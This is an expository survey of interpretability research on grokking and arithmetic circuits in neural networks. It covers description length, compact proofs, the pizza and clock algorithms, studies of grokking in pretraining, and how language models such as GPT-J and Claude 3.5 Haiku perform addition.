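### Complexity during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues measured description length during training by compressing the weights. Ordinary file compression hardly helps, because the weights contain so much random detail from the starting values and from training. The researchers therefore simplified each network first:

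1. They replaced the weight tables with approximations that use fewer independent directions, and rounded the numbers.
2. They checked that this changed the training loss by less than a set limit, usually 1 nat.
3. They compressed the result with bzip2, a standard program.
4. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file.

The size of that file is an upper limit on the network's complexity, since a better method might compress it further.

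The researchers trained transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the pairs. In networks that grokked, complexity rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity generally stayed high. The same rise and fall appeared with other limits on the loss, which matters because a limit of 1 nat is loose. If a network starts with a loss near zero, the simplified version can give the right answer a typical probability of only 37%.

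How clearly the pattern appeared depended on the method of compression:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| bzip2 alone | almost flat throughout training |
| Rounding, then bzip2 | a rise and fall with the team's own regularisation, but no clear pattern for addition and subtraction with weight decay alone |
| Fewer directions and rounding, then bzip2 | a rise and fall on all four tasks with the team's own regularisation |

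That regularisation combines weight decay, noise in the weights and a penalty on the number of independent directions. The penalty encourages the kind of structure that the compression method exploits, so it accounts for some of the fall in complexity. But it applied from the start, so it does not obviously explain why the fall coincided with generalisation. The experiments are good evidence that the generalising networks were simpler than the memorising ones, but weaker evidence that ordinary weight decay produces equally compressible networks.

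The final networks were still not simple in absolute terms. DeMoss and colleagues report compressing them to files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression produces. For a one-layer network, that would leave roughly 200,000 bits, more than twice the size of the table. They also used a standard formula that gives an upper bound on a network's error on unseen examples, based on its complexity. With about 2,550 training pairs, the formula is informative only if the network compresses to less than about 5,000 bits, and none did.

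### Compact proofs

You can also test how much structure a network has by trying to prove that it works, as Wu and colleagues did for permutations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this method on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

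Testing every input requires running this network 16.8 million times. A shorter proof guarantees only a minimum accuracy, because it uses the worst case for everything the explanation of the network leaves out. One such proof shows that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
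| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the network's tables with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. Shorter ones generally needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

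Small errors with no apparent pattern were the main obstacle. In the real networks, they mostly cancel out or stay small, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for them adding up in the worst possible way. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the circuit is complicated, that the explanation is incomplete, or that the worst case is much worse than what actually happens. A strong guarantee from a short proof is easier to interpret, because the network must have the structure that the proof uses.

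### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues applied this approach to modular addition, in transformers with fixed attention that use the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had tested every input to show what the neurons in such networks compute together, and Yip and colleagues explain how the neurons compute it.

Most neurons have one main frequency. For a neuron with input phase φ, the incoming signal is proportional to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If there were a neuron for every possible phase, their total would be an integral, the area under a curve:

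∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of phases, and the right-hand side is the familiar score. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights.

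In their main network, which adds modulo 59, the error of this approximation was 3% to 5% for each of the four key frequencies. A proof that didn't test every pair of inputs could only guarantee errors below 48% to 70%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output. The error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

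This explanation simplifies a large table of weights to one formula and a list of phases, but the network uses far more neurons than it needs. For frequency 12, the gaps between phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. The gaps vary about as much as they would if the phases were random. Nine neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases would approximate the integral to within 2%, which is better than the trained network does.

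The neurons also do something that the basic pizza algorithm leaves out. The clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the network's logits, and the pizza formula only 86%, although attention is fixed. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the main wave gives almost no signal, but −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the second wave supports the right answer. When a and b are equal, the second wave slightly weakens a signal that is already strong. The right answer's lead therefore depends less on the gap between a and b, as in the clock algorithm. Adding the second wave makes the circuit longer to describe but its answers more reliable.

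### What follows from modular addition

The evidence that grokked circuits are convoluted counts against the claim that training finds the shortest program or the smallest circuit. A two-neuron circuit exists, nine neurons could replace over a hundred, and the trained weights take far more bits to store than the table of answers. This evidence is compatible with the claim that training with weight decay favours circuits that get large margins from small weights. The theorem and the experiments on two-layer networks support that claim, and the efficiency results for transformers are consistent with it. DeMoss and colleagues' results support the more modest claim that a network's description length falls when it generalises, but not to the minimum possible.

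Training may favour general circuits without preferring simple ones. Each training example strengthens the parts of the network that help with it, so a general circuit that helps with every example is strengthened more often than a memorised answer that helps with only one. This could favour the general circuit even if it were more complicated. Modular addition makes it hard to separate this explanation from a preference for simplicity, because the general algorithm also has a short description.

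Modular addition is also unusually symmetrical. Adding any number is a shift around the circle, so waves break the problem into small, independent pieces. No one has found such symmetry in writing a plausible next sentence, and the solution with the smallest weights there might be a large collection of partial rules. Researchers also already knew the mathematics of waves and could recognise it in the weights. They have explained the networks with neat solutions most fully, while many of Zhong and colleagues' networks remain unclassified. The explained circuits may therefore be neater than what training typically produces, even on modular addition.

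## Whether language-model pretraining groks

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. It differs from the grokking experiments in several ways:

| | Nanda and colleagues' main run | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 3,800 sums, each repeated thousands of times | billions or trillions of tokens, most of them used about once |
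| Tasks | one | very many at the same time |
| Weight decay per step | 0.1% | much weaker, for example 0.003% |

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are common choices for language models, a weight that gets no gradient from the training examples takes about 23,000 steps to shrink by half, instead of 700.

If grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, the most important difference between grokking experiments and pretraining is how often examples repeat, because a memorised answer helps only when its example appears again. In a single pass of pretraining, nearly every batch of text is new to the model, so the training loss already measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The overall loss therefore cannot show perfect performance on training data alongside failure on new data.

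Real text repeats some things, such as famous quotations and well-known facts, and the two kinds of circuit could still compete over these. But each task would have its own critical dataset size. The same text might contain too few examples for a model to generalise on one task and more than enough for another, so the model would be unlikely to grok everything at once.

Weaker weight decay matters less because, in Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency, it slows the switch from a memorizing circuit to a general one but does not affect how much data the switch requires.

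### Abrupt learning without grokking

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, argue that grokking occurs on tasks that networks learn suddenly even with unlimited data. In one experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. With plenty of data, the loss dropped abruptly for each digit of the answer in turn. With only 700 sums and weight decay, the network memorised first and grokked later. They had to adjust the number of sums by hand to get close enough to the critical dataset size.

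They suggest that learning is sudden when a circuit has several parts that are useless alone. One example is the circuit behind an induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is "A", the head finds the earlier "A" and predicts "B". It relies on another head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each position. While neither head works, improving one hardly lowers the loss. As one gets better, the other becomes more useful, so both improve faster and faster.

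Induction heads also form abruptly in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments by Olsson and colleagues in which these heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models became much better at using earlier text during that period, but the overall loss showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do what an induction head does. One-layer models developed this ability, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it sooner. This supports the idea that induction heads were delayed because two parts had to develop together.

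Nanda and Lieberum speculate that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the average of many small jumps. If 1,000 circuits each lowered the average loss by 0.001 nats at different times, the loss would fall by one nat without a visible step. But such a jump is not grokking, because the model did not memorise the answers first.

Nanda later warned, in a review of the same post, that treating grokking as a key to how language models learn can be misleading. He describes it as a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right and the network trains repeatedly on the same data. He still sees it as a hint that individual circuits may form suddenly, but wants much more evidence from real models. He also thinks "true reasoning" is probably a mix of many circuits, each with its own transition, rather than one ability that a model suddenly groks.

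*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows how easily a single run can mislead. In networks with about 12,000 weights, single runs suggested that some tasks were too hard for the network, that the number of processor threads could switch grokking on or off, and that graphics processors suppressed it. None of these findings held up in repeated runs with different random seeds.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents grokking as a possible answer to the shortage of high-quality text, since training for longer might turn memorisation into understanding without new data. The experiments on modular addition give little support for this as a general remedy, because networks trained on too few sums did not generalise before the runs ended. Nanda also points out that repeated data can make large language models generalise worse, and that there is no reason to expect a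 repeated sample to be the right size for grokking.

### Steps between memorising and generalising

Whether we should expect language models to grok also depends on how a network gets from stored answers to a general circuit. It might merge narrow circuits into broader ones, which would be strengthened by more of the training examples. For instance, one attention head could take over two answers that separate heads had stored. Further merging could produce rules that hold for some unseen inputs, such as "add a and b" for totals below 113, and eventually a circuit that handles every input. Each merger would help a little, so performance would improve smoothly.

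Modular addition may be a special case in which networks cannot learn this way. If the only good solutions are a stored table and the exact procedure, a network has no partly general circuit to learn in between, and its accuracy on unseen examples stays flat until it starts relying on the exact procedure. Language has many intermediate solutions, as the progression from word frequencies to longer word sequences shows. On this view, networks normally learn by gradual merging, and grokking is the exception.

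The evidence from arithmetic mostly fits the special-case view. In arithmetic modulo 97 and 113, accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed during the long delay. Both numbers are prime, so the answer has no exact coarser part, such as whether it is odd or even, that a network could learn first. On tables of 64 symbols, where such parts exist, Gu and colleagues' networks tended to learn them first. But the lack of an intermediate stage applies only to the network's answers, since the excluded loss showed that the general circuit was growing gradually inside.

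The delay may also grow very quickly with the complexity of the task. Grokking would then seem rare only because researchers seldom train on complex tasks for long enough to see it.

### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found grokking on a task closer to what language models do. They tested whether a transformer could combine two facts it knows, which they call composition, without writing out the intermediate step. For example, a model that knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born.

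The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts. The training data also included many two-step facts, such as the birth year of Barack's wife, built from only 95% of the single facts. They then tested the network on two kinds of unseen two-step fact: new combinations of facts from the 95%, and combinations of facts from the other 5%, which the network had seen only individually.

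After about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations from the 95% had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. The network did not generalise to combinations from the remaining 5%, even after 2 million steps.

In a second task, the network had to compare two entities, such as by saying which of two people was younger. It grokked this task too, and this time it also generalised to facts it had seen in training but never in a comparison.

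Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network stores its facts. They swapped in activity from slightly different questions and used the logit lens, which applies the network's output weights to an intermediate layer's activity to see which token scores highest.

For composition, the lower layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the upper layers then look up her birth year. The lower layers already identified Michelle before grokking, while the second lookup developed during it. The second lookup needs its facts stored in the upper layers, but training doesn't push the network to store a fact there unless it occurs as a second step in the training data, and the facts in the 5% never do.

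When the task is to compare two people's ages, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers compare them. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and can compare facts it has never had to combine before. So a network can grok a task and still apply what it learned to only some of the facts it knows.

### How much data counts as enough

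Wang and colleagues found that the speed of generalisation depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in the training data, not on the total amount of data. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so there was no long delay. Adding more entities at the same ratio hardly changed the delay relative to the time needed to fit the data.

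A count of stored facts suggests why. If A is the number of single facts and r is the ratio, then, roughly,

memorising circuit: (1 + r) × A facts
general circuit: at most 2 × A facts

With r = 7.2, as in the run described above, memorising takes about four times as much storage. Adding entities increases A in both lines and leaves the comparison unchanged.

Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two ideas are compatible. Addition modulo 113 has a fixed number of symbols, so every extra training sum raises the number of sums per symbol. A larger dataset of invented facts can contain more to learn as well as more evidence.

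Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for a critical data size in real text. They trained one-layer transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative, and encouraged grokking by making the initial weights ten times larger than usual and using weak weight decay. On IMDB film reviews, the network fitted its training data quickly, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed near chance (50%) before jumping to about 87% after about 350,000 steps.

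The threshold was less sharp than in modular addition. Networks trained on too few film reviews to generalise well still reached about 67% accuracy, and training on a tenth of the Yelp reviews lowered performance by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues had to discard most of the Yelp reviews to produce grokking, because with more data the network memorised and generalised at the same time. Larger networks needed more film reviews to generalise well.

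Zhu and colleagues conjecture that grokking is a fundamental process that large datasets and modern training methods hide by making it too fast to notice. Their experiments show that a small network can grok a language task when researchers slow its learning. However, the networks classified whole reviews instead of predicting the next token, and the experiments do not show that the same process happens faster in ordinary pretraining.

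### The same curve without the same circuit

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions what grokking adds. It uses Wang and colleagues' composition task, but with a transformer that shares weights across several layers, so a fact stored once is available for both steps of the composition. This network did grok combinations of facts it had seen only separately. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps, but its answers on these combinations settled only after about a million.

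He and colleagues then trained another network with extra questions that used each of those facts in both the first and the second step. Within 300,000 steps, all of its correct answers on the test combinations went through the right intermediate entity, such as Michelle, just as in the grokked network. They conclude that a network learns this route early, from facts it often has to combine, and that grokking gradually connects other facts to it over long training rather than creating a new way of reasoning. Enough varied examples can connect those facts faster, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results at high ratios.

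When the extra questions used the facts only in the second step, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the logit lens did not detect the intermediate entity in the middle layers. The entity could have been there in a form that the logit lens cannot detect. But when He and colleagues taught this network 2,000 new facts, it memorised them and failed to combine them with old ones, which suggests that it did work differently.

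The properly grokked network did better. It could use a new fact in the first step immediately, but in the second step only after much more training or more examples. These results apply only to transformers that share weights between layers, and most language models do not.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that went through its training data roughly once. They examined ten copies of the model saved at different points in training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, and measured generalisation with benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and science. Before each benchmark test, they briefly fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

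Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many training texts. Li and colleagues matched groups of these texts to similar test questions and found that accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this "local grokking" because different groups went through it at different times.

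OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many sets of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the model increasingly sent different texts through similar experts. The similarity of the texts' paths through the experts correlated with benchmark accuracy at about 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. But two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

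The definition of memorisation is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in a single pass, the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on that text. The model is then predicting unseen text well, which earlier grokking studies might have counted as generalisation. The model also keeps training on new text after the loss on a group has settled, and that text could be improving its benchmark scores. In modular addition, the training data stay the same, so new examples cannot explain the improvement there.

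The researchers also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time. This makes the jumps look sharper, because each group's accuracy has to rise around that point, whatever the cause.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the same study's fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the gains. They also criticise the study for defining grokking without a held-back set of examples. They trained their own small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, on web text for 2,000 steps. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to an ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketches".

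They called a pair of sentences "exposed" if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical rule, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on the others. Randomly dividing the same pairs generally did not produce such long delays. A sixth kind showed no delay. The overall training loss fell smoothly while the models learned different rules at different times, as Nanda and Lieberum's averaging idea would predict.

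This comparison is cleaner, but it does not show that the models memorised the phrases first. Muckatira and colleagues note that a model may have been trained on other phrases that follow the same rule. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which a model learns earlier anyway, and random divisions don't control for that. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model reached 80%.

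The studies use different definitions of grokking:

| Study | The model has fitted the data when | It has generalised when | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | it answers nearly all training equations correctly | it answers nearly all unseen equations correctly | many thousands |
| Wang and colleagues | it answers over 99% of training questions correctly | it combines facts in new ways | about a thousand |
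| Zhu and colleagues | it classifies nearly all training reviews correctly | its accuracy on new reviews levels off at a high value | many |
| Li and colleagues | its loss on a training text is low and stable | its benchmark scores rise | about one |
| Muckatira and colleagues | it reaches 80% on pairs with exposed phrases | it reaches 80% on the other pairs | no more than one |

In the first three, a network has almost perfect accuracy on examples it trains on repeatedly while still failing on many new ones. Neither study of pretraining found this. Li and colleagues say that pretraining does not show the original kind of grokking, in which a network first memorises most of its data and later generalises to most test examples at about the same time. If any delay between learning familiar examples and generalising to unfamiliar ones counts as grokking, a model that learns common cases before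 rare ones will appear to grok.

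## How language models do arithmetic

Learning curves cannot show which circuits a language model ends up with, so researchers have to examine its internals. Arithmetic is a good test case because every problem has one right answer, and researchers can compare what they find with the circuits that small networks learn for modular addition. Three teams have analysed addition in pretrained language models, and their descriptions sound incompatible. One describes a bag of heuristics, another a clock, and the third two parallel paths, one that computes the answer's rough size and one that computes its last digit.

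### Finding the circuit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed four language models with between 6 and 70 billion weights: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. The researchers gave them problems such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so each model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass (one run through its layers).

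To find which parts of the model were involved in arithmetic, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on 226 − 68, but replaced the activity of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activity from a run on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how much each replacement shifted probability from 158, the right answer, to 38, the answer to the other problem.

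In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads had much effect on the answer. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers do most of the remaining computation. A linear readout could extract the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To check how much of the behaviour this circuit explains, the team replaced everything outside it with its average activity and calculated

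faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

Each term is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and the baseline is the model with every part replaced by its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average, which is not the same as 96% accuracy, because the ratio falls below 1 whenever a wrong answer has even a slightly higher logit than the right one.

About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness, a total of 3,200 for each operation. An addition table for the numbers from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries, so the circuit cannot be a stored table with one neuron per entry.

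### The rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues then recorded how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers, and which answers its output weights promoted. Many neurons followed a recognisable rule:

| Type of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | the answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the answer is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | the second number ends in 8 |
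| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same, so a subtraction gives 0 |
| Several answers (division only) | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Several rules apply to 226 − 68. A neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another rule applies because 226 is even, and another because 68 ends in 8. Rules that depend on only one of the two numbers often don't promote sensible answers directly. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules indirect heuristics and think later layers use their output.

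Each rule on its own raises the right answer's logit only slightly. Suppose that the range rule and two others of the same types each add one point:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the real model, the rules have different strengths and many more of them apply, but their contributions add up in the same way.

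To classify the neurons, the researchers compared each one with a long list of possible rules. For a rule that covered 500 problems, for example, they took the 500 on which the neuron was most active, or contributed most to the right answer. If the rule covered at least 60% of these, they counted the neuron as following it. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The researchers could not clearly identify a pattern in the other 9%. They acknowledge that their list contains only rules that people recognise. The 60% threshold also means that a neuron can count as following a rule when up to 40% of the problems selected for it fall outside that rule.

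### Removing the rules

If the models use these rules to do arithmetic, removing the neurons that implement one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems that rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 problems it covered and 100 it did not, all of which the models had answered correctly in the original setup. Average accuracy on the covered problems fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on the other problems. The models still solved most of the covered problems, partly because other rules also supported each answer.

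They also chose which neurons to remove for each problem. For 226 − 68, they removed neurons whose rules fit 226, 68 or 158. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit, so the rules can be used to predict which neurons a given answer depends on. But the test doesn't show that the neurons work independently, because a neuron that receives an already computed 158 from an earlier layer would also be active for answers between 150 and 180.

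In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average. The researchers had expected that a model might fail on a problem because too few rules covered it. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong. This small difference suggests that the rules sometimes respond too weakly or promote the right answer too little.

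The models also varied widely in accuracy:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two weaker models overstate how well they divide, because the task uses whole-number division and half of the problems have the answer 0. The team looked for circuits only on problems the models got right, so the results for Pythia and GPT-J cover a minority of additions and subtractions.

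### Heuristics during training

A network might start with heuristics and later replace them with an algorithm, much as grokking replaces memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They analysed copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

The heuristic neurons in the final model took on their roles gradually during training. At earlier steps, these neurons already accounted for an average of 79% of what all heuristic neurons at those steps contributed to performance. At every step tested, removing 25 matching heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism or that an algorithm later replaced them.

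This differs from grokking, but Pythia never became good at three-digit arithmetic, and the analysis does not cover the first 23,000 training steps, so we cannot tell from it whether a model that learns arithmetic well would also keep its heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to simple early strategies, but do not settle whether regularisation would help.

### Numbers on a helix

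In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started by studying how models represent numbers rather than by studying neurons. They tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction or introduction before each problem. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

After GPT-J's first layer, the activity for a number contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats with the last digit, and a wave of period 2 separates odd from even. The activity also had a part that grew roughly in a straight line with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave of period 100 and combined everything into one formula:

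helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a table of weights fitted to the model's activity. With one wave, the formula describes a helix, which goes around a circle and along a line at the same time as the number increases. With four waves, there are four circles that share one line.

A good fit would not show that the model uses this structure. The researchers therefore ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, inserted a reconstruction of the activity for the original first number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. Each result is the largest rise at any layer:

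| What they inserted | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The model's actual activity | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activity varies most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the nine directions that capture the most variation in the model's activity. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the rest, but one fitted to the numbers in random order did not work. Removing the helix for a number harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity for that number. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and whole-number division by 5, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

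### A clock in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds by a version of the clock algorithm found in small transformers:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

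The evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from the layers' outputs and how they affect the answer. A helix for a + b described the output of layers 14 to 18 increasingly well, and this output affected the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the output affected the logits more directly. The neurons' inputs mostly followed waves in a and b before layer 19, and waves in a + b afterwards.

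When researchers left about 1% of GPT-J's neurons unchanged and replaced the others with their average activity, the model still got 80% of arithmetic problems right. They then fitted a sum of waves and straight lines to the input of each of the 4,587 unchanged neurons. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about three-quarters of the performance.

How the neurons turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the neurons use the angle-addition identities, but could not isolate that calculation. The neurons might instead use something like the pizza algorithm, whose logits the clock formula also fits fairly well. The helix for a + b had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

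One possible reason is that Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from its input. This could let a neuron directly multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, the step that was hard for the small transformers. GPT-J's neurons only apply a fixed function to a weighted sum.

### Why GPT-J is often wrong by 10

When GPT-J answered incorrectly with a number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. A simplified version of the clock produces the same kind of error. Suppose the logit of each candidate is the sum of four cosines, one for each period, all equally weighted. For 36 + 59 = 95, this gives:

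| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.0** |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.8 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

The three short periods cannot separate answers that differ by 10, so only the longest one gives 95 a higher score than 85, and the margin is small. None of the four separates 95 from 195, so a model needs something else to do that, such as the straight line or a wave of period 200. Kantamneni and Tegmark found period 200 in many neurons' effects on the logits.

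They also checked whether GPT-J was failing to carry a 1. If it were, answers that were 10 too low would have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not. The researchers therefore suspect that the errors arise when the model turns the helix into logits. GPT-J also tended to give lower logits to larger candidate answers, which would explain why its wrong answers were more often too low than too high.

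A straight line alone would be a poor basis for addition, because neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that small errors can change the answer. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an almost perfect correlation, then tried to do addition by summing positions along it. For answers up to 100, this method got less than 20% right, while GPT-J got over 80%. Small errors matter less on circles with short periods, where neighbouring numbers are much further apart.

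### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined two-digit addition in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers, made up of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
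- The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together, these point to 95. The last-digit path resembles a memorised addition table for single digits, and the researchers explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of separate information about each number and is active only if that sum is positive. The weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same four numbers in the same positions. If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add to 4 and 6, so it cannot detect a sum of exactly 5 in one step.

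The substitute does not reproduce Haiku's MLP layers exactly, so the researchers tested the paths by changing features in the real model. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the size estimate largely intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91.

The model also used its memorised last-digit rules outside problems written with a plus sign. The "6 plus 9" feature, for example, was active in citations where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

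### Whether the three accounts conflict

A model can build heuristics from waves. Suppose a neuron adds three waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, each of which peaks at numbers ending in 8. The total is 3 for those numbers and at most 0.5 for all others. If the neuron then subtracts 1 and outputs zero for negative results, it is active only for numbers ending in 8, which is one of the digit-pattern rules. A wave of period 100 with a similar cut-off gives a range that repeats every hundred, and the straight line can pick out one of the repetitions. Nikankin and colleagues also say that their heuristics rely on wave features, but they consider the waves only part of the mechanism.

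A few rules can also amount to an exact procedure. If the size estimate is always within 4 of the answer and the last digit is always right, only one answer fits both, and the model doesn't need to carry a 1. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95, because 85 and 105 are more than 4 away from 92. If the estimate is too far off, the answer is usually wrong by 10. GPT-J's errors therefore fit this method as well as they fit the clock. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's terms, the short periods supply the last digit, and the line and the longest period supply the size.

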